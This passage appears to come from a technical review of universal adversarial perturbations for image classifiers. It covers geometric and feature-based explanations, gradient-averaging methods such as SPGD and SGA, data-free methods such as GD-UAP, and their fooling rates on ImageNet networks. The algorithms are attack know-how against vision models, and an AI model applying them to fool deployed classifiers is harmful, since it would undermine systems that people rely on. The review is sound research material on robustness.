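Their own theorem, for classifiers with two labels, uses quantities that are easier to measure. One is the margin, the classifier's score divided by the length of its gradient, which estimates the distance to the boundary. The other is how much of the gradient lies in the subspace the attacker draws the perturbation from. The fooling rate is high if most margins are small compared with the budget and most gradients have a substantial part in the subspace. This supports using leading singular vectors. As with the flat model, though, an attacker limited to one dimension may still need a different sign for different images.

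Dohmatob's team also proved that, without any knowledge of the classifier, a random vector about √d times shorter than a typical image can fool nearly all images of one label, provided that the label's region is bounded and its images fill it evenly. On ImageNet that length would be on the order of 130. Much longer random vectors fool few ImageNet images, so natural photographs evidently don't fill their regions this way.

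### Hidden layers that amplify the same input

A network's output depends on its hidden layers, so another way to look for a universal perturbation is to find the input that disturbs one of those layers most. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, did this with the layer's Jacobian J(x), a matrix of slopes that show how each of the layer's outputs responds to each pixel value of the image x. Adding a small perturbation v changes the layer's outputs by approximately J(x)v. Khrulkov and Oseledets therefore looked for the v that gives

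maximum of Σ ‖J(x)v‖_q^q over the images x, subject to ‖v‖ₚ = L.

The solution is called a (p, q)-singular vector of the stacked Jacobians. With p = q = 2, it is an ordinary singular vector, the direction that the layer amplifies most across the images taken together. Khrulkov and Oseledets used the max-norm for v and mostly set q to 10. The objective contains no labels and has the same value for v and −v.

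For 64 images and an early layer of VGG-19, the stacked matrix would take up about 30 terabytes, so the method never builds it. The algorithm repeatedly multiplies v by the matrix and by its transpose, using backpropagation to compute the products directly and rescaling the result each time. This is a version of the power method, a standard way to find the leading eigenvector of a matrix.

With a max-norm of 10, perturbations computed from 64 images fooled VGG-19 on 60% of the 50,000 validation images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet-50 on 44%. With only 16 images, the rate on VGG-19 was still 56%. When Khrulkov and Oseledets ran the original algorithm on 128 images, it reached only about 20%. The perturbation computed on VGG-19 also fooled the other two networks more often than their own perturbations did, with rates of 60% on VGG-16 and 47% on ResNet-50. This perturbation looks like a pattern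 of edges, and Khrulkov and Oseledets suggested that it transfers because networks of every design learn to detect edges in their early layers.

The largest disturbance doesn't fool the most images, so the objective explains only part of a perturbation's success. On VGG-19, the perturbation that fooled 60% of images came from a layer with a singular value of 785, while perturbations from later layers with singular values of 1,275 and 3,064 fooled 33% and 52%. The comparison is rough because layers differ in the scale of their outputs, but the method doesn't explain why disturbing one layer changes the final label more often than disturbing another.

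*On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (Lei, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why so few examples can be enough. Lei's team studied neural networks that correct errors in transmitted signals, and computed the leading singular vector of the loss gradients. This is the case p = q = 2 of Khrulkov and Oseledets's objective, with the loss in place of a hidden layer. They proved an upper bound on the angle between the direction found from N examples and the direction for the whole distribution. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and grows only slowly with the number of input dimensions. The bound is useful only if one direction clearly dominates the gradients.

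In one test, a decoder failed on about one block of data in 1,500 without a perturbation and one in 1,200 with random noise. A universal perturbation with the same norm limit as the noise raised this to one in 160. The test did not involve images, so it shows that other kinds of data can also share vulnerable directions.

### The perturbation as a dominant feature

The explanations so far all treat the perturbation as pushing an image across a boundary. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) instead proposes that the network recognises features in the perturbation itself, and that the image is little more than noise.

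Their evidence comes from logits, the label scores that the network later converts into probabilities. They ran VGG-19 on an image alone, on a second input alone, and on the sum of the two, then measured how strongly the logits of the sum correlated with those of each part. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of logits rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

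Zhang's team first tried this measure on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum of the two photographs the same label as one of them, and in 96% of those pairs, that photograph was the one with the higher correlation. When the team added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the correlation between the logits of a photograph and those of its noisy version was 0.91, so the photograph still determined most of the network's response.

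The team computed a universal perturbation to make the network answer "sea lion". It changed no pixel value by more than about 0.04, yet when it was added to a photograph, the logits of the sum correlated strongly with those of the perturbation and hardly at all with those of the photograph. Image-specific perturbations changed the label, but the logits of the sum remained closer to the photograph's. Such a perturbation seems to form a feature only in combination with the image it was made for.

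This account fits the dominant labels described earlier, because if the perturbation supplies the features, many different photographs should get the same label. It also led Zhang's team to compute perturbations on unrelated photographs, and these were almost as effective.

The evidence is strongest for targeted perturbations, which push every image towards a chosen label. The dominance was weaker for an untargeted perturbation, the kind the original algorithm produces. The features are also not common to all networks. The "sea lion" perturbation for VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 on 36.7% of images, but ResNet-152 labelled only 0.01% of them "sea lion", so it was responding to something other than sea lion features.

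Sun, Sun and Zhao looked for the same dominance inside the network in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025). They converted a layer's outputs into shares that add up to 1 and computed the entropy of those shares, which is high when many neurons contribute and low when a few dominate. With four neurons, equal shares give an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 0.17.

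In the early layers of ResNet-50, images had similar entropies with and without the perturbation. In the deepest layers, perturbed images had much lower entropies than clean ones, close to the entropy of the perturbation alone. The team saw similar results on six other networks, so a perturbation seems to take over gradually as the signal passes through the network. The team made these perturbations with a method from Zhang's group, and they were also targeted, so the experiment doesn't show whether untargeted ones dominate to the same degree.

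### How training creates shared directions

The geometric accounts and the feature account may describe the same thing. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018) found the most strongly curved directions for each class and measured how the class scores changed along them. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, one direction looked like faint diamond-shaped stripes. Adding enough of this pattern made the network classify a deer, or almost any other image, as a frog. Subtracting it often had the same effect, as expected from a boundary that curves around the images.

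They then kept only the components of the images along chosen directions. Keeping a relatively small number of strongly curved directions preserved much of the networks' accuracy, while the flattest directions contributed little. Perturbations from several attacks, including the original UAP algorithm, also had most of their length along these curved directions. The researchers found the same pattern in classification accuracy when they used the leading singular vectors of many DeepFool perturbations, which approximate the boundary normals.

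Explanations based on normals, curvature and features all lead to directions that a network uses to tell classes apart. Zhang's group disagrees with Jetley's about the role of curvature, and holds that the perturbation contains features of its own, whatever the shape of the boundary. But both groups agree that the network is responding to something it learned to use. It is still unclear why training produces a few directions that matter for so many images.

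Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that this must happen in a simple setting. They considered networks with one hidden layer and two labels, trained with infinitely small gradient steps on examples that are nearly perpendicular to one another. Once training has driven the loss to zero, a single vector can flip the predicted label of every training example. This vector is proportional to the sum of the positive examples minus the sum of the negative ones. As with the cat and the dog, subtracting it flips the positive examples and adding it flips the negative ones.

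This vector can be far shorter than √d, although a different network could classify the same examples correctly and withstand perturbations of length on the order of √d. The vector depends only on the training data, so it works on every network that such training can produce. This may explain why perturbations transfer between networks. The proof covers only training sets that are small relative to the number of input dimensions, but in the paper's experiments the same vector also changed the predicted class of almost all examples in much larger sets. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) extends the result to new examples when the data form well-separated clusters.

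*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) showed that gradient descent can make such networks easy to fool when each label covers several clusters of images, as "dog" covers many breeds. A robust network could give each cluster its own neuron, but gradient descent makes each neuron's weights approach an average of the cluster centres, so the network's output for different images depends on nearly the same direction. With k clusters, the perturbation needed to fool this network can be about √k times shorter than for the robust one, or ten times shorter with 100 clusters. Training on a separate label for each cluster removed the weakness in theory, and finer labels also improved robustness in experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. It is still a conjecture that averaging causes most of the vulnerability of deep networks with 1,000 labels.

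More recent work considers superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions must therefore overlap, so a small push along several of them can add up to a large change in another. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows in small artificial networks and vision transformers that attacks can exploit this overlap. The overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable, but the experiments do not show that it is necessary.

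The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites results in which vulnerability to adversarial perturbations more than tripled as superposition formed, but notes that much of the evidence from trained networks relies on indirect measures of the features. This research concerns adversarial perturbations in general, and superposition could explain a universal one only if the same overlaps between features affected the network's response to most images.

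## What the training images contribute

The directions to which a network over-responds are a property of the network, but the gradients used to find them depend on the input as well as the weights. The gradient at one photograph mixes directions that matter for most images with others that matter only for that photograph. Training images let an attacker measure gradients at natural photographs, and averaging those gradients over many images removes most of what is specific to each image.

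### The averaged objective

Most methods since 2018 look for the perturbation v that gives

maximum of (1/n) Σ L(xᵢ + v, yᵢ), subject to ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ.

The sum runs over n training images, L is the loss, and yᵢ is usually the label that the network gives the clean image xᵢ. Computing all n gradients for every update would be slow, so Shafahi and colleagues worked in batches. For a batch B, a step size α and a max-norm bound, one update is

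g = (1/|B|) Σ ∇L(xᵢ + v, yᵢ), over the images in B

v ← clip(v + α · sign(g))

Later papers call this method SPGD, for stochastic projected gradient descent. It replaces the original algorithm's DeepFool search with a single gradient per image, which a graphics processor can compute for a whole batch in parallel. Shafahi's team ran both methods for 10 passes over the same 5,000 ImageNet images. On GoogLeNet, the original algorithm took 9,856 seconds and reduced validation accuracy from 69.7% to 40.7%. SPGD took 482 seconds and reduced it to 19.8%. On VGG-16, SPGD was about six times as fast and reduced accuracy to 22.5%, compared with 36.0% for the original algorithm.

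Taking the sign of the gradient fixes the size of each step, which makes the method less sensitive to the choice of α. In a test on CIFAR-10, a network's accuracy was 42.6% after steps along the raw gradient and 13.8% after signed steps. However, taking the sign discards the information about which pixels matter most.

### Meanings of "batch-free"

A method without a batch is not necessarily a method without images. "Batch-free" can mean three different things.

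A data-free method computes the perturbation v from the network alone. It has no training images to average over, so it needs a different objective.

It can also mean that each update uses only one image. The original UAP algorithm and SPGD with a batch size of 1 both work this way, but the final vector still depends on the whole set of photographs.

Finally, the term can describe the input of a generator, a network that turns random numbers into a perturbation. In *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020) built a generator called GUAP, which takes a single noise vector as input. Their "batch size of 1" refers to this vector, not to the number of photographs. Each training update applies one perturbation from GUAP to a whole batch of photographs and adjusts the generator's weights according to the loss on that batch. For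 ImageNet, the team trained GUAP on 10,000 photographs. One version, which also shifts pixels, fooled GoogLeNet on about 80% of validation images after training on 1,000 photographs and on just over 60% after training on 500.

### Gradients that cancel

Suppose the gradient of the loss at two pixels is (0.6, 0.1) for a photograph of a zebra and (−0.6, 0.1) for a photograph of a teapot. Brightening the first pixel raises the loss on the zebra and lowers the loss on the teapot by the same amount. The average gradient is (0, 0.1), so the shared update does not change the first pixel and brightens the second.

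An attacker with only the zebra photograph would mostly change the first pixel. A step of length 1 along the zebra's gradient raises the zebra's loss by 0.61 but lowers the teapot's by 0.58. A step of the same length along the average gradient raises both losses by 0.1. That is only a sixth of the first step's effect on the zebra, which helps to explain why universal perturbations need larger budgets than image-specific ones.

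With thousands of images, exact cancellation is rare, and averaging over more of them recovers the shared part of the gradient more reliably. Suppose the gradient at some pixel averages 0.01 over all photographs but varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the gradient from a single photograph has the right sign 54% of the time. The standard deviation of an average over n images shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the average has the right sign 84% of the time for a batch of 100 and 94% of the time for a batch of 250.

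### One image that dominates the loss

Averaging causes its own problem because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Suppose one perturbation gives four images losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 20. A loss of 0.1 leaves the original label with a probability of 90%, so only the fourth image's label changes. Another perturbation gives every image a loss of 3, which cuts the probability of each original label to 5% and would normally change all four labels. The first perturbation has the higher average loss, 5.1 compared with 3, so maximizing the average loss selects it even though it fools fewer images. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) calls this a "winner-takes-all tendency".

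GUAP avoids it by replacing each image's loss L with log(1 + L), the scaled cross-entropy. The perturbation that fools one image now averages 0.83 and the one that fools four averages 1.39, which reverses the ranking. The change also affects the gradient, since

∇ log(1 + L) = ∇L / (1 + L).

Each image's gradient therefore has a weight of 1/(1 + L), which is about 0.91 for a loss of 0.1 and 0.05 for a loss of 20.

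This correction matters because plain cross-entropy gives the most weight to images that the perturbation already fools. The slope of the loss with respect to the original label's score has a magnitude of 1 − p, where p is that label's probability. This is about 0.10 for an image that keeps its original label with a loss of 0.1, and almost exactly 1 for a fooled image with a loss of 20. The fooled image therefore has about ten times the weight of the other, before backpropagation through the rest of the network. After scaling, the slopes are 0.087 and 0.048, so the image that keeps its label has nearly twice the weight of the fooled one. In the GUAP experiments on CIFAR-10, the scaled loss converged faster than plain cross-entropy and gave better results through most of the training.

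Shafahi's team instead capped each image's loss at 9, which it reaches when the label's probability falls to about 0.01%. An image above the cap has a gradient of zero, so in the example the update would depend only on the three images not yet fooled. The logarithm, by contrast, reduces a fooled image's weight but never removes it. On Inception-V3, a successor to GoogLeNet, perturbations computed with the cap were stronger than those computed without it.

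### Gradient noise and aggregation

Even with a well-behaved loss, the gradient of a small batch is noisy, and taking its sign makes the noise more harmful. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, illustrate this with two successive gradients at four pixels:

(−0.01, 0.10, 0.05, 0.70)

(1.00, 0.02, 0.30, −0.01)

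Their signs are (−1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, −1), which add up to (0, 2, 2, 0). The first and last pixels have the largest gradients but end up unchanged, because a negligible gradient of the opposite sign cancels each large one. If the attacker adds the gradients before taking the sign, the sum is (0.99, 0.12, 0.35, 0.69), and all four pixels get brighter.

Larger batches give steadier gradients and need fewer sign operations. Liu's team found that perturbations made with larger batches fooled more images up to a point, but very large batches made them less effective. The team explains this decline using research on training neural networks, where training with large batches tends to settle in sharp optima, solutions that work well only under the exact conditions of training. The noise of small batches helps to escape such optima. A perturbation at a sharp optimum would lose much of its effect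 on a new image or a different network.

Their remedy, stochastic gradient aggregation (SGA), combines the two batch sizes. For VGG-16, one update works as follows:

1. Take 250 images and make a temporary copy of v.
2. Pick 10 of these images at random, compute their average gradient with the temporary copy added, and move the copy one signed step.
3. Repeat the previous step until it has run 100 times, and add up the raw gradients.
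4. Discard the copy and move v one step along the signs of the sum.

Noise can change the temporary copy's direction, but v moves only along the sum of the gradients, and the algorithm takes the sign of that sum only once. SGA also computes many more gradients than SPGD, which alone might explain an improvement. To test this, Liu's team ran the same inner loop but kept the temporary copy as the new v. This version fooled far fewer images, so the way SGA combines the gradients matters, not only their number.

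The aggregation in SGA helps most when training images are scarce. With 500 images, SGA raised the average fooling rate on five networks from 63.0% to 78.6%, and the rate on GoogLeNet from 41.7% to 68.3%. With 10,000 images, it raised the average from 92.8% to 95.3% and made no difference on GoogLeNet.

However, SPGD may do poorly with 500 images partly because it makes too few updates. In 20 passes with batches of 250, it makes only 40 updates with 500 images, compared with 800 with 10,000.

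### Search without gradients

An attacker who can't compute gradients can try many perturbations and keep those that fool the most images. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) does this with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with 50 random candidates and scores each by its misclassification rate on 64 images, minus a penalty if its norm exceeds a limit. The limit tightens over the 64 generations. In each generation, the algorithm selects parents from the better candidates and creates new candidates by taking each pixel value at random from one of two parents. It then replaces 0.5% of the values in some candidates with random numbers.

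Noise between batches also affects this method. At first the team used new images in every generation, but a candidate that did well on one batch could fail on the next, and the search did not improve steadily. Keeping each batch for four generations solved the problem. A full run therefore uses 16 batches, or up to 1,024 images.

The team ran the search on GoogLeNet, and the resulting perturbation reduced its accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6%. The same perturbation reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 30.9% and ViT-B/16's from 81.1% to 58.2%. An evolutionary method from 2024 needed 1,408 rounds to reduce GoogLeNet's accuracy to 44.6%. Its perturbation was also more visible, with a mean squared change of 394 per pixel value, compared with less than 50 for the new one.

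Most of the progress within a run came from shrinking the perturbation. In one example from the paper, the norm fell from about 110 to about 40 over 64 generations, while the misclassification rate rose only from 51.6% to 54.7%. The candidates in the first generation were still close to random, and GoogLeNet misclassifies about 30% of clean images anyway. SPGD left GoogLeNet with an accuracy of 19.8%, but it had a max-norm bound of 10 instead of a norm penalty, so the budgets are not directly comparable. The gap is still wide enough to suggest that gradients are a considerable advantage.

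Finite differences offer a compromise in which an attacker changes the input slightly, observes how the output changes, and estimates the slope from the difference. *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* (2025) applies this to handwritten digits, looking for a perturbation that works on all images of a given digit, such as 4. Every estimate requires more queries to the network, so the method stops rewarding further changes to an image once the network misclassifies it by a set margin, and uses its queries on the images that are harder to fool. This is Shafahi's cap with the added purpose of saving queries.

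### How many images an attack needs

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached a fooling rate of just over 30% on GoogLeNet with 500 images, but later researchers could not reproduce it. Liu's team got 16.6% from the original algorithm with the same number of images. Zhang and colleagues got 15.9% in 2025, not far above the 10% that random noise achieves.

The 2025 comparison shows how much this depends on the method. DM-UAP, in the last row, is the team's own method. The averages cover AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, each attacked with the perturbation computed on that same network.

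| Method | GoogLeNet, 10,000 images | GoogLeNet, 500 images | Five networks, 10,000 images | Five networks, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original UAP algorithm | 55.0% | 15.9% | 69.4% | 27.1% |
| SPGD | 86.1% | 55.4% | 91.7% | 60.4% |
| SGA | 88.5% | 68.1% | 94.5% | 77.9% |
| AT-UAP | 92.6% | 80.6% | 94.7% | 86.6% |
| DM-UAP | 93.3% | 88.1% | 95.9% | 92.3% |

With 10,000 images, the four later methods are within about 4 percentage points of one another on average. With 500, they differ by up to 32 points, and DM-UAP does better with 500 images than SPGD does with 10,000.

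AT-UAP and DM-UAP alter each image to make the network harder to fool on it, then use the altered image to update the perturbation v. AT-UAP changes the image slightly to lower the network's loss on its current label, then updates v to raise the loss on the altered image. DM-UAP also alters the network. For each batch, it takes ten small steps that change a copy of the weights to lower the loss on the clean images, then ten steps that change the images, and then updates v. The limits on these changes grow with each pass. A perturbation that works against many slightly different networks and images is less likely to depend on peculiarities of the original 500 images, so the variations seem to partly make up for having so few.

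In the team's tests, alternating between changing the network and changing the images after every small step gave worse results than leaving both unchanged. DM-UAP is also slower than SPGD, taking 2 hours and 21 minutes on VGG-16 compared with 28 minutes.

Liu's team and the DM-UAP team both found that fooling rates level off as the training set grows. Shafahi's team saw the largest improvement on Inception-V3 when the number of images rose above 1,000, the number of classes. They made 100 passes over the set of 500 images and 10 over the largest sets, so a lack of updates is unlikely to explain the poor results with few images. On CIFAR-10, a generator in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) fooled ResNet-101 on 17.1% of validation images after training on 50 images and on 80.2% after training on a fifth of the training set, and using the rest of the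 set added little.

### Which images an attack needs

The kind of image can matter as much as the number. Mopuri and colleagues ran the original algorithm on 10,000 photographs from Places-205, a collection of scenes such as kitchens and beaches, to attack networks trained on ImageNet. The perturbation fooled GoogLeNet on 28.17% of ImageNet images, compared with 78.9% in the 2016 experiment. The rate for CaffeNet fell less, from 93.3% to 73.09%. In the reverse test, perturbations computed from ImageNet photographs attacked versions of the networks trained on Places-205, fooling GoogLeNet on 52.53% of images and CaffeNet on 77.21%.

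Mopuri's team then replaced the training images with Gaussian noise of the same average brightness and roughly the same range. On GoogLeNet, the fooling rate fell to 10.56%, about the same as the 10.29% they measured for a random perturbation. With no input, the original algorithm did not converge.

A possible reason is that the decision boundaries DeepFool finds around noise have little in common with those around photographs. If so, a perturbation can change the labels of the noise images without moving photographs across any boundary. Scenes resemble ImageNet photographs more than noise does, and they preserve more of the effect, which fits this explanation.

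Universal perturbations do not always have this dependence. The 2020 study that treated perturbations as features used a different loss and obtained almost full-strength perturbations from unrelated photographs. Using the same Gaussian noise, Mopuri's team also fooled GoogLeNet far more often when they maximised the activity of the network's layers instead of trying to change labels.

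## Perturbations made without images: overfiring the network's features

The original algorithm and SPGD choose every step by its effect on the labels of photographs, so an attacker without photographs needs something else to measure. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) introduced the first method for computing a universal perturbation from the network alone. The method feeds the perturbation to the network as if it were an image and adjusts it so that the hidden layers respond as strongly as the norm bound allows.

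In a convolutional network, each convolution layer slides many small filters across its input. Each filter is a pattern of weights, such as an edge at a certain angle. At every position, the filter computes a weighted sum of the input, which is large where the input matches the pattern. A function called ReLU then replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The results, called activations, are the input to the next layer.

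A perturbation can make filters respond strongly to things that are not in the photograph. The next layer then receives misleading input, so its activations are wrong too, and the errors can build up until the network gives the wrong label. Mopuri and colleagues call this overfiring the network's features.

### The objective

The 2017 method starts with random noise between −10 and 10 and minimises

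Loss = −log( m₁(v) · m₂(v) · … · m_K(v) ), subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ 10

where mᵢ(v) is the average activation of layer i when the perturbation v is the only input, and K is the number of layers used. The formula contains neither images nor labels.

The team found that multiplying the layers' activations gave stronger perturbations than adding them. Suppose two layers have average activations of 100 and 1. Raising the first by 10% adds 10 to the sum, while doubling the second adds only 1, so a method that maximised the sum would mostly ignore the second layer. The logarithm of the product rises by 0.10 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, because it depends on each layer's relative growth. A layer with small activations therefore counts as much as one with large activations.

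GD-UAP, the 2018 successor from Mopuri and colleagues, replaces the average with the 2-norm:

Loss = −log( ‖l₁(v)‖₂ · ‖l₂(v)‖₂ · … · ‖l_K(v)‖₂ )

Here lᵢ(v) is the vector of all activations in layer i. The norm gives more weight to strong activations than the average does. For example, the activations (1, 1, 1, 1) and (4, 0, 0, 0) both have an average of 1, but their norms are 2 and 4. The team computed perturbations with each loss, using real photographs as input in both cases. The norm raised the fooling rate by 3.2 points on CaffeNet, 5.1 on VGG-16 and 1.3 on ResNet-152.

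### The choice of layers

Both methods apply the loss only to convolution layers. In Mopuri's tests this worked better than including the final layers, which turn the activations into label scores. GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 contain blocks of several convolutions, so for these networks GD-UAP uses only the last layer of each block and any convolutions outside the blocks. The resulting perturbations fooled about as many images as those computed with every intermediate layer, and took less computation.

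In *TRM-UAP*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) object that this loss treats all the chosen layers alike. Early layers detect general patterns that many networks share, while the deepest layers detect patterns more specific to one network, so a perturbation that overfires those layers may transfer poorly. Their method therefore leaves out some of the deeper layers. For ResNet-152, it maximises the positive activations of only the first 30% of layers.

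GD-UAP ignores negative sums. A filter whose sum is slightly below zero has an activation of zero after ReLU, so it adds nothing to the loss and has no gradient. TRM-UAP adds a term that shrinks the negative sums, which pushes some of them above zero, where the main term can increase them further. This term raised the fooling rate of perturbations computed on ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet by around 8 to 18 percentage points.

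In another experiment, Liu's team computed one perturbation from the first 80% of VGG-16's layers and another from the last 20%. VGG-16 labelled the first perturbation "theater curtain" on its own, and most often gave the same label to photographs with that perturbation added. It labelled the second "obelisk" on its own, but its most common label for photographs with that perturbation added was "brass". The perturbation from the early layers evidently kept more of its own effect when combined with photographs.

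### Saturation and rescaling

The perturbation soon reaches the norm bound. Once a value is at 10, clipping cancels any further increase, so most of the gradient has no effect. *Fast Feature Fool* therefore shrinks the perturbation to the range from −5 to 5 every 300 iterations. For example, a perturbation with the values (10, −10, 4) becomes (5, −5, 2). This preserves its pattern while letting every value move in either direction.

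Late in the run, the perturbation may need more than 300 iterations to reach the bound again, so a fixed schedule can shrink it while it is still growing. GD-UAP tracks the share of values at the bound and halves the perturbation only when that share has almost stopped rising. The threshold is an increase of 0.001% per iteration, or about 1.5 of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 image. Mopuri's team reports that this adaptive rule consistently gave better results.

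The 2017 method also worked slightly better when it started from the finished perturbation for VGG-F, a small network, instead of random noise. Its fooling rates on GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 rose by 2.2 to 2.5 points.

### Computed alone, used on photographs

The method's main weakness is that it computes the perturbation under conditions that differ from those of the attack. During the computation, the input ranges from −10 to 10. The attack adds the perturbation to a photograph with values from 0 to 255, so the perturbation's range is less than 8% as wide as the photograph's. The photograph then largely determines which filters have positive sums.

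If the perturbation adds 5 to a filter's sum, the activation is 5 when the perturbation is the only input, and the loss counts this as a success. But on a photograph that contributes −40, the perturbation only raises the sum to −35, so the activation is still zero. The opposite error is also possible. If the perturbation adds −5 to another filter's sum, the activation is zero when the perturbation is the only input, so the loss doesn't count it, even though the perturbation would lower the activation from 40 to 35 on a photograph that contributes 40.

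The attack depends on the change l(x + v) − l(x), while the loss measures l(v). The two would be equal in a purely linear network. Khrulkov and Oseledets avoid this mismatch by computing the Jacobian at real photographs, which a data-free method doesn't have.

The first layer is an exception. A convolution is linear, so before the first ReLU the change is

W(x + v) − Wx = Wv

where W is the matrix of the layer's weights. The photograph x cancels out, and the attacker can compute the change exactly from the weights. Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, extend this reasoning to deeper layers. ReLU can never increase the distance between two inputs, and the same holds for the other nonlinear layers in the networks they consider, so any amplification must come from the linear layers. Their method finds the direction that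 each linear layer amplifies most, then looks for a perturbation that reaches every layer pointing close to that direction. Using only half of the linear layers reduced its success rate by just 4%.

This helps explain why the weights can be enough to compute a strong perturbation. The perturbation may still fail on a given photograph, because ReLU can remove much of the amplified signal, and how much it removes depends on the photograph.

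Mopuri's team measured how well the loss predicts the change on real photographs. At several points while computing a perturbation for VGG-16, they compared ‖f(v)‖₂ with ‖f(x + v) − f(x)‖₂, where f is the output of the last convolution layer. The two were not approximately equal, so the network did not behave linearly even for such small perturbations. But they were strongly correlated, and the method depends on that. The relative change in the activations also grew from layer to layer, as expected if errors build up.

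The perturbation changed the activations entering VGG-16's final layer by an average of 87% of their original size, and its fooling rate was 45%. Versions of the method that use noise images or real photographs, described below, changed the activations by 114% and 317%, with fooling rates of 63% and 78%. Larger changes fooled more images, but not in proportion. The team reports a change of only 0.06% for random noise, which is hard to reconcile with the 8.6% of labels that the noise changed.

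Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, provide further evidence that the perturbation's own features survive on a photograph. They repeated the group's 2020 comparison of network responses for untargeted perturbations and extended it to VGG-16's hidden layers. In most layers, especially the deep ones, the response to a perturbed photograph was much closer to the response to the perturbation alone than to the response to the clean photograph. They found broadly the same pattern for GD-UAP, although the perturbation dominated less in the last few layers. They suggest this is because GD-UAP's loss covers every layer instead of only the output.

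### Noise with the range of a photograph

GD-UAP can reduce the mismatch by adding the perturbation to artificial noise images during the computation. Mopuri's team draw the pixel values of these images from a normal distribution. Its mean is that of the training images, and its spread is set so that 99.9% of the values fall between 0 and 255. With a mean in the middle of this range, the standard deviation would be about 39. The loss becomes

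Loss = −Σ log( ‖l₁(d + v)‖₂ · … · ‖l_K(d + v)‖₂ ), summed over noise images d

The team call this the range prior, because the noise contains little information about the training images except their brightness range. They generate one noise image twice the size of the network's input and use random crops of it, with some blurring and rotation for variety.

With the noise added, some filters have sums far above zero and others far below, as they would on a photograph. A perturbation that raises activations under these conditions is more likely to raise them in an attack. But the noise contains no objects or textures, which makes it a much poorer substitute for a photograph in the deeper layers. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, Lee, Song and Son (2025) attribute the limited transfer of perturbations computed from noise to this lack of content.

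If the attacker has training images, GD-UAP can use them in place of the noise. The loss stays the same, so the perturbation is still not optimized to change any label.

### Fooling rates on ImageNet classifiers

The table compares fooling rates on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with a max-norm bound of 10 and each perturbation tested on the network it was computed for. The last column comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues because the GD-UAP paper misstates some of their results, for example listing 80.8% for VGG-19 instead of 77.8%.

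| Network | Random noise | Fast Feature Fool | GD-UAP, no prior | GD-UAP, range prior | GD-UAP, real images | Original UAP algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 12.9% | 80.92% | 84.88% | 87.02% | 91.54% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 12.62% | 81.59% | 85.96% | 91.81% | 92.64% | 93.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 10.29% | 56.44% | 58.62% | 71.44% | 83.54% | 78.9% |
| VGG-16 | 8.62% | 47.10% | 45.47% | 63.08% | 77.77% | 78.3% |
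| VGG-19 | 8.40% | 43.62% | 40.68% | 64.67% | 75.51% | 77.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 8.99% | – | 29.78% | 37.3% | 66.68% | 84.0% |

Even without a prior, GD-UAP fools every network at least three times as often as random noise. The range prior raises the average fooling rate from 57.6% to 69.2%, and real images raise it to 81.3%. On VGG-16 and VGG-19, GD-UAP outperforms its 2017 predecessor only with a prior, and does slightly worse without one.

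Real images help much more on some networks than on others. Compared with the range prior, they raise the fooling rate by less than 1 point on VGG-F but by 29 points on ResNet-152. VGG-F has only a few layers and ResNet-152 has about 150, so in ResNet-152 the photograph can alter the perturbation's effect at many more stages. Depth can't fully explain the difference, because GoogLeNet is deeper than VGG-16 but easier to fool without images.

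With real images, GD-UAP does better than the original algorithm on GoogLeNet and comes within 3 points of it on four other networks, although GD-UAP's loss ignores labels. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes that the original algorithm beat the data-free method only with about 10,000 images or more.

Data-free methods are also fast. *Fast Feature Fool* reports run times of 69 seconds for VGG-F, 54 for CaffeNet and 128 for GoogLeNet. On the same three networks, the original algorithm took between 58 minutes and almost 4 hours with 10,000 images.

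Data-free perturbations lose less of their advantage over noise than the original algorithm's perturbations do when an attacker applies them to a different network. GD-UAP perturbations made with the range prior fooled the other five networks on an average of 45.1% of images, compared with 52.3% for the original algorithm. This 7-point gap is about half the 15-point gap on the networks the perturbations were computed for.

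In the transfer tests, the perturbation computed for VGG-F, a much smaller network, fooled ResNet-152 on 40.7% of images, while the one computed for ResNet-152 itself fooled it on only 37.3%. The original algorithm found a perturbation that fooled it on 84.0%. The 37.3% rate is therefore low because the objective failed to find stronger perturbations, not because ResNet-152 is robust.

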